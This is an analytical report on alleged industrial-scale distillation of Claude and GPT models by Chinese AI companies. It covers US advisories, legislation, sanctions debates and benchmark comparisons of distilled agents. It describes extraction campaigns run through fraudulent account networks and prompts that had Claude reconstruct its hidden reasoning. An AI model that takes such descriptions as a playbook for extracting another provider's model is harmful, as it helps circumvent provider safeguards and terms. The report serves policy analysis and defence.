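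A distiller can use Claude to collect tasks, which are slow to write by hand. For example, Claude writes thousands of customer requests, each with a rule for deciding whether the outcome was correct, and the student practises on them through RL. The student writes every attempt itself, so the loss need not include any solution by Claude. Anthropic reports that distillers generate tens of thousands of tasks this way.

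It can also use Claude as a grader. The student handles a request, and Claude marks the attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A typical way to turn the marks into a reward is

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the correct refund has a weight of 3, and explaining the policy and being polite have weights of 1 each. An attempt that gets the refund right and is polite, but explains nothing, earns (3 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.8. Grading of this kind is useful for work that no program can check, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for it.

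Because of these different uses, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. If an agent needs about 40 exchanges per attempt, MiniMax's 13 million would make about 325,000 trajectories, roughly three times as many as OpenThinkerAgent-32B was trained on, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would make fewer than 4,000. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges graded one attempt, they would cover only 3% of the attempts in the RL run on a 32B model described in its R1 paper, although DeepSeek could have covered more by using them to train its own grader. If each exchange produced a task for RL, however, 150,000 would be a very large collection.

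The distinction may also explain why companies with good open teachers available still used Claude. The strongest model was the worst teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments, but the students in those experiments were copying its text. A student doesn't need to imitate a model that only sets its problems or grades its work.

DeepSeek also tried to get around hidden reasoning. Its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces too. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still give a student model intermediate steps to learn from.

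### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI endorsed the accusations in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026), which names the same four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

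The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year.

The advisory names the models each company used but gives little evidence for it. Intelligence agencies often have reasons to keep their sources secret, so release dates are one of the few things a reader can check. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The table lists ten of them in order of release, with DeepSeek's two models in italics.

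| Model | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-V3* | *December 2024* |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | *January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the ten models listed came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model. If the agencies mean GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, only GPT-4o mini came out early enough to have contributed.

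The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times, ending with V3.2 in December, and that version could have been trained on outputs from every model on the list. But three of the American models were released after mid-2025, when the agencies say this phase ended. Most likely, someone merged a longer list of models DeepSeek had queried with the names of its two best-known releases.

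The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence.

None of this clears DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available before V3, and Anthropic's evidence about Claude is separate. DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3's pretraining data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

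The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research, including experiments on data. Most people who misread the figure took it for the cost of the whole project.

### What Chinese documents show

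For an investigation in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents in which Chinese researchers and companies describe their own use of American models. AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several programming agents.

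In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They included a cyberwarfare unit of the People's Liberation Army that distilled GPT-3.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

These documents are better evidence that the practice is common than anything the providers have published, because the people involved wrote them. They are weaker evidence for the large covert campaigns, because the examples from universities and Alibaba are modest in scale, openly published, and use models that were several generations old by late 2026. The Shanghai group's 10,750 examples are comparable to the data behind many Western student projects.

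Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because an American model only has to answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

### The Chinese replies

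Chinese officials have both denied the accusations and defended the practice. In April 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. When American and Chinese officials discussed the subject in Chengdu in July, the US Commerce Department's delegation warned that collecting outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

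The argument became public that month when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's recently released Fable through an internal platform that switched between methods of access. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own advances, according to AskFuzz, a service that summarises news reports.

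China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It argued that the accusations lack evidence, that Chinese models are released too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that American companies distil Chinese models too.

The second argument is somewhat persuasive for K3. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a long time to pretrain, so Fable's outputs can only have entered the last stages of its training. But developers normally use such data in those stages, and if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a company can redirect its collection within a day.

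The third argument is correct, at least for American researchers. NVIDIA's terminal agents learned from DeepSeek-V3.2, and SERA and OpenThinkerAgent learned from Z.ai's GLM models. However, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid training competing models on their outputs. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a less fitting example of an American double standard. The US company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers found Kimi's name in the model's internal label. Building on Kimi K2.5 meant further training an open-weight model, which doesn't require collecting another model's outputs.

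Fudan University's argument about the history is more persuasive. American academics trained Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models in 2023, and few people called it theft. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also noted the irony of such complaints from a company that trained its models on internet data without permission.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as smears and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the ministry did not address any of the claims about individual companies, and that the companies were not known to have done so either. Either could easily have challenged the mismatched dates.

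Sources also disagree on how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### NSTM-4 and the Model Theft Act

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Kratsios signed. It accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", but names no company. It also concedes that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals, although they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing intelligence with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices for defence with them,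 and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises NSTM-4 for not identifying the legal powers the government would use or how it would enforce them. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs much. The State Department acted quickly, however. On 24 April it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

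Congress was already considering a bill with more detail. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* and IAPS explain how it would work:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify the foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and the resellers that supply fraudulent accounts. It would report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.
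2. The government would publish a list of the attackers, set up a confidential channel through which companies could report attacks, and issue guidance on defence.
3. A committee of several government departments would vote on adding the attackers to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to anyone on that list, and officials normally refuse it.
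4. The president could also freeze the attackers' property and ban transactions with them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but would not have to.

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), puts the bill's spending at about $35 million up to 2031. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. H.R. 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it and put the Chinese labs on the Entity List.

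A smaller bipartisan bill followed in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, would develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### What competitors may tell each other

A distiller that loses access to one provider can move to another, so providers would benefit from sharing information about distillers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allows.

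Agreements among competitors to refuse service to particular customers draw antitrust scrutiny, and a shared list of suspected distillers could look like one. Just Security expects courts to accept a narrow exchange of technical information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. But a court would weigh the benefits and harms case by case, and cautious company lawyers will hold back from sharing until they know whether it is legal.

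There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress put that protection into law a year later. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the Just Security article's author, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The Model Theft Act doesn't address antitrust, an omission that IAPS counts among the Act's main gaps. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier that year.

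Any exemption would need tight limits. The three companies compete with open-weight models on price, and they could use permission to coordinate against "distillers" as cover for acting together against cheaper rivals.

### The link to chip controls

Anthropic says that distillation undermines export controls, because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips can take abilities from a model trained on such chips. It also says that the controls remain worthwhile, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. It adds that people who cite China's progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking the part of that progress that came from American models.

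The two arguments are compatible if distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs without reducing it to zero. The size of the reduction depends on the size of the student. Ai2 started SERA with 32 GPUs, and no realistic export control can keep that many from a Chinese company. A model the size of K3 needs vastly more for pretraining and RL, so the controls can still have an effect on models of that size.

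IAPS therefore wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when deciding on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to look at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Kratsios similarly accused Moonshot of using advanced NVIDIA servers that were either newly acquired or located in Thailand. On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the US government said it would tighten the restrictions again.

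### The argument over sanctions

As of mid-November, the US government had apparently not sanctioned or listed any company for distillation, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to. The September advisory attributed blame but imposed no penalties.

Just Security argues that this leaves Chinese labs with large benefits and almost no penalties. When a provider closes an account, a new one soon replaces it, and only a government can impose heavy penalties for the campaigns. The article recommends starting with the Entity List and escalating to IEEPA sanctions if necessary. It approves of the bill letting the president choose, because a threat the president can withdraw gives the labs a reason to stop.

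Wildeford and Bearman would also use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which allows sanctions on those who commit significant trade secret theft and on those who materially support them, such as resellers. These sanctions could hurt companies such as Alibaba that do a lot of business outside China. The government first used the act in February 2026, but it is untested whether a model's outputs can reveal a "trade secret". IAPS wants Congress to settle the question by declaring that the companies identified under the Model Theft Act have engaged in such theft.

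All of these proposals are weakened by the fact that nobody has publicly shown how much the campaigns contributed to any company's models. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge this, but a reader of their article complained that they do so in one sentence while treating distillation as a grave threat throughout. Just Security agrees that there is little public evidence and sees this as a reason to begin with the bill's official assessment. That seems the right order, and the assessment would also let the government publish something more careful than the September advisory.

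Nathan Lambert argues that a crackdown would burden legitimate distillation and the people who use Chinese open models. Whether it would burden legitimate distillation depends heavily on how the law defines an attack. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes criticism that the bill relies too much on breaches of a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. Critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That definition would probably exclude the Shanghai group's 10,750 examples but would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes. The critics also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, so that the list doesn't simply repeat American AI companies' allegations.

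American academics face less direct risk because the bill targets entities from countries of concern, but they could still lose access to the models they build on. SERA, OpenThinkerAgent and Nemotron-Terminal all started from Alibaba's Qwen, and the advisory names Alibaba as well as the companies that made their teacher models. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, but future versions and the services that host them are more vulnerable.

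The Entity List mainly restricts what American companies may send to a listed company, though cloud providers and model-hosting sites would have to screen their customers and partners more carefully. IEEPA sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licences. Just Security acknowledges that they would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on Chinese models. The Treasury could reduce the damage with general licences that permit continued use of published weights. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off their access.

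Z.ai's history is a reason to doubt that the milder measure would be enough. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai later released the GLM models whose outputs were used to train SERA and OpenThinkerAgent, and if the September advisory is right, it was still distilling GPT and Claude well over a year after the listing.

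## How close distilled agents come to the frontier

Supporters of sanctions believe that distillation brings a developer close to the frontier. The open projects provide direct evidence on this, because their developers published methods, data and scores. Chinese companies disclose much less about their training data, so the evidence about them is indirect.

### Scores on the same benchmarks

The table compares well-documented distilled agents of up to 40 billion parameters with closed models available in June 2026. R&D World (2026) collected the closed models' scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Open-SWE-Agent comes from NVIDIA, where Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected 207,489 trajectories from two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B,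 for *Open-SWE-Traces*.

| Agent | Date | Harness | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | January 2026 | SWE-agent | 54.2% | | |
| Scale-SWE-Agent (30B) | February 2026 | OpenHands | 64.0% | | |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | By June 2026 | Terminus 2 | 41.9% | | 27.9% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | June 2026 | Terminus 2 | 54.0% | | 30.7% |
| Open-SWE-Agent (30B) | June 2026 | SWE-agent | 61.7% | 36.8% | |
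| Terminal-Universe-27B | September 2026 | Terminus 2 | | | 58.1% |
| *GPT-5.5* | By June 2026 | Codex CLI (terminal tasks) | | 58.6% | 83.4% |
| *Claude Opus 4.8* | By June 2026 | mini-SWE-agent (terminal tasks) | 88.6% | 69.2% | 82.7% |
| *Claude Fable 5* | June 2026 | mini-SWE-agent (terminal tasks) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 84.3% |

If "near-frontier" means within ten points of the best public model, none of the small agents qualifies on any of these benchmarks. Terminal-Universe-27B is 26 points behind Fable 5. Open-SWE-Agent is 33 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 43 behind on SWE-bench Pro. Stronger successors to Fable 5 have since come out, so the gaps are probably wider now.

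Scale-SWE-Agent came closest to the frontier when it was released. It scored 64.0%, about 17 points below the 80.9% that Ahmad and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5, but by June it was 31 points below Fable 5. It scored only 59.2% when NVIDIA's team tested it in their own setup, and it failed on most SWE-bench Pro tasks.

The rows are not perfectly comparable. SERA ran with 64,000 tokens of context and Open-SWE-Agent with 262,000, which probably accounts for part of the difference between them. Fable 5's safeguards also lowered its score. Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, reports that they were triggered in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%.

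SWE-bench Verified may exaggerate the closed models' lead. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500, most of which have tests that reject correct solutions. Fable 5 scores 95%, which means it failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have memorised the official fix for some of them. But the gap is even wider on SWE-bench Pro, so memorised fixes probably don't explain most of it.

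A large part of each small agent's score comes from the model it started from. Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before distillation. According to *Terminal-Universe*, distillation added 11.9 points, which closed 42% of the gap to the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, at 74.5%. Alibaba's Qwen team led the work, and both the student and the teacher are Alibaba models. The best terminal score in the table therefore reflects a large company distilling its own model rather than a small team working through an API.

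### Longer work

Agents have a weakness that single tasks don't reveal but that matters in real jobs, where requests keep coming. EvoCode-Bench v2 tests for it with 26 programming projects, each made up of 5 to 15 successive requests. The agent has to keep its earlier work functioning as it adds to it. One measure is the share of individual checks the agent passes. The other counts only the requests it completes before its first failure, and a request counts if any of four runs gets that far.

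Terminal-Universe-27B passed 76.1% of the checks, and its teacher passed 83.4%. On the stricter measure, the student scored 20.1% and the teacher 39.8%. The student was only 7.3 points behind on individual checks but made about half as much progress through a project, as one would expect if errors compound.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. One client in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, plus photorealistic renders in two colours of gold. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's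 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so Fable 5.2 would probably score higher.

The developers of the small agents in the table report neither a score on this index nor a time horizon. The evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. An agent trained on bug fixes and terminal sessions has had little practice at the work most freelance projects require, so it would probably score very low on the index.

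One wider comparison includes a small model, though not one of these distilled agents. The analyst firm Signal65 gave Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemma-4-31B the same agent and document tasks. After weighting, Gemma made 7.9 times as many errors as Fable 5.1, which fully completed 276 of the 280 agent tasks.

Even frontier models cannot yet reliably do an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

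### What a $2,000 budget leaves out

SERA's $2,000 pays for the teacher's trajectories and the student's fine-tuning. A small team that follows the recipe borrows the most expensive inputs, and has other bills besides:

- Alibaba paid for the pretraining of Qwen 3-32B. For a sense of scale, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, cost $5.6 million, or 2,800 times SERA's budget.
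- Z.ai developed the teachers, and Ai2 paid only for their output.
- SERA took its tasks from public codebases and did without tests. Recipes with tests need much more. Ahmad and colleagues drew on an existing collection of over 32,000 programming tasks, each with a container to run it in.
- Failed experiments cost money too. Renting the 32 GPUs that SERA's team started with would come to about $46,000 a month at $2 an hour each.
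- Someone has to run the finished agent. A single GPU at the same price costs about $17,500 a year, so six weeks of continuous work costs as much as the training did.

Task environments may be the hardest of these to replace. *Terminal-Universe* started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution, and doubled the data in three ways. Adding new environments raised the student's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 53.2% to 56.0%. Adding a second task to each original environment raised it to 53.8%, and adding a second solution to each original task raised it to 53.9%. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence at best.

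The team reconstructed its environments from other people's trajectories. A program replayed the file operations in each trajectory to restore the files as they were before the agent changed them. This recovered an average of about three files per terminal environment, so Qwen3.7-Max wrote the missing ones, along with new tasks and tests. The process produced about 37,000 usable environments, but it required a strong model.

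### How much the Chinese laboratories gained

A company like Moonshot pretrains its own models and runs its own RL, so it borrows much less from frontier models than a small team does. It mainly lacks chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company get close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had about a third of it.

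Epoch admits that the evidence for that guess is patchy. Results from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by a hundred times or more on MATH, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its pipeline.

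US agencies go much further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. One way to test that claim is to estimate how much text the companies could have collected. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and gets 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot combined. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so that much text could help substantially.

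That estimate may be far too high for agent data. In an agent's run, each exchange sends the whole history back to the model, which adds only a short output. In the Open-SWE-Traces data, the teacher models wrote about 230 to 310 tokens per turn. At 300 tokens each, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 5 billion tokens written by Claude, and SFT trains the student only on those tokens. The true figure depends on what the prompts asked for, which Anthropic has described only in outline.

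Lambert believes that data distilled from frontier models mainly helps a model start learning a new skill, and that most of the improvement then comes from RL. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could use a frontier model's answers to CritPt-style problems for a first round of SFT.

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra reaches a similar view in a blog post. He argues that the large gains come from RL with automatic checking, where another model's text is harmful. Initial examples from another model save time, but a laboratory can do without them, as DeepSeek showed when it trained R1-Zero with RL alone. He also points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out their reasoning. Chinese companies could do the same, he says, but use Claude because it is cheaper.

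Millidge's argument has a gap. He says RL is limited mainly by the supply of varied tasks and reliable checks, but Anthropic says distillers used Claude to write tasks and grade attempts, which would add to that supply. *Terminal-Universe* shows that a strong model can supply tasks and tests in bulk. So even if RL produces most of the improvement, some of that improvement may depend on the stronger model's help, and "seeding" would then understate how much it contributes.

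Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest models as graders, arguing that graders are messy and Fable is too expensive. But the price alone doesn't seem prohibitive. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5, so reading an attempt of 50,000 tokens would cost $0.50. Five million attempts would cost $2.5 million, which a company training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could afford. It would be harder to send that many long requests through disguised accounts fast enough to keep an RL run going.

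It is also unclear how much agents need the first examples. The 8B agent that *SETA* trained with RL came within about a point of NVIDIA's distilled 8B student on Terminal-Bench 2.0, though that is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026. He found no Chinese equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written training data, and he believes independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack enough of this data. He expected laboratories inside large companies to need distillation less, because they can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's June accusation does not fit that expectation well, since the largest distillation campaign it has reported came from operators it links to Alibaba. Xu predicts that a complete cut-off would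 be a temporary setback, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines.

Lambert and Millidge are probably right that distillation accounts for a minority of what these models can do. Distillation may still save a laboratory months of work in a new field, which could matter a great deal to a company trying to catch up.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3, though it could help later models. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same objection, writing sarcastically that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

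The real interval was longer, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives forced Anthropic to pull the model for a time. It probably returned on 1 July.

Xian also responds to a claim that the agencies did not make, since Fable's outputs could have entered only the last stages of K3's training. The interval was probably long enough for a round of SFT but would have left Moonshot little time for the long RL phase that usually follows.

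K3 was therefore plausibly trained on some Fable data, but that data is unlikely to have had a large effect on its abilities. Moonshot's training records or the government's evidence could settle the matter, but neither is public. Moonshot had also allegedly made 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models by February, early enough for that data to influence far more of K3's training.

### The gap on Epoch's index

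The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. SCSP read approximate values off Epoch's chart and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead shrank to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

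The American frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or 1.2 points a month. At that pace, the lead equaled two or three months in January 2025, seven in November and four when K3 came out. These figures are crude because progress comes in jumps and the earlier values were estimated by eye.

In April 2026, Epoch described the lag of open models as roughly constant. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, thought the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

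It is impossible to tell from these movements alone what caused them, because several things were changing at once, including access to chips, published research, researchers moving between companies, and distillation. Epoch explains the steady lag by a steady ratio of compute, without invoking distillation.

The American lead tripled between January and November 2025, although the agencies say DeepSeek was distilling twelve American models for part of that time. This could mean that distillation does little, or that the lead would have grown even more without it. Deciding between these explanations would require a second version of the same Chinese model, trained without American outputs.

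The index may also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Interconnects says the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks has this effect, and Epoch suspects that distilled models generally do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other work.

### Weaker teachers in pretraining

The dispute so far concerns the later stages of training, but developers can also distil during pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested whether this requires a strong teacher. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens each, then paired each teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens.

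The student's loss mixed ordinary pretraining with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) · L_LM + α · KL(p ‖ q)

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss on real text, p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and α sets how much the student follows the teacher. For each pair, Lu and Liu tried six values of α and kept the best.

A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%, even though it was smaller than the student and trained on less data. Such weak teachers worked best with a low α. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student produced a 4.3% gain, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8B teacher and 2.8% for the 8B teacher.

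These percentages are relative to the student's score of about 40% without a teacher, so the best and worst of the three differ by only about half a point. Larger teachers also did better on some other measures. An 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens produced the largest gain in predicting unfamiliar kinds of text, 8.9%. The experiments provide stronger evidence that a weak teacher can help than that a strong one can hurt.

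The result means the Chinese laboratories don't need Claude or GPT for this kind of distillation. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, which closed APIs withhold, but a company can get them from its own older or smaller models. However, Lu and Liu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and did not study agents, so we can't infer from their result whether a frontier teacher is needed later in training.

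### Narrow tasks, broad work and a moving frontier

On narrow tasks, a small student can match a much larger model. OpenThinkerAgent-32B came within a point of its teacher at calling functions, and SERA's Django specialist did about as well as a teacher three times its size. In both cases the teacher was an open-weight model. A small student may be enough for a company that needs one well-defined skill.

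On broad agent work, by contrast, distilled students typically closed between 40% and 70% of the gap to their teachers, which were themselves behind the frontier. Distillation has produced useful assistants of up to 40 billion parameters for routine programming and terminal work, but no distilled agent in that size range came within ten points of the best public model on the benchmarks compared here.

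Keeping pace may be even harder, because old training data loses value as starting models improve. *Terminal-Universe* trained Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 public trajectories from earlier agents, and the model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When Qwen3.7-Max solved the same tasks again in rebuilt environments, training on the new solutions raised the score to 52.1%. The public trajectories would have helped a model from 2025, but each time a team adopts a stronger starting model, it also needs a better teacher to keep up.

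The providers' cheaper models are improving as well. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship, at about 15% of the cost per task. Small distilled agents compete on price with models like Sol, which customers can use without training anything. The benchmarks are also changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the best small terminal agent in the table has scores only on versions 2.0 and 2.1.

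## Whether API terms can be enforced

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had ever sought damages or an injunction under such terms; providers had only suspended accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The 2026 accusations brought more account bans and calls for sanctions but apparently no lawsuit over distillation itself, although a breach of contract on that scale would normally end up in court.

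Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, suspect that providers avoid suing because they might lose. They wrote before the 2026 campaigns, and some of their arguments apply better to an ordinary customer than to a company that uses false accounts to hide its identity.

### What the terms forbid

Under its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The two exceptions allow customers to train models that sort or classify data, provided they don't make those models available to others, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service.

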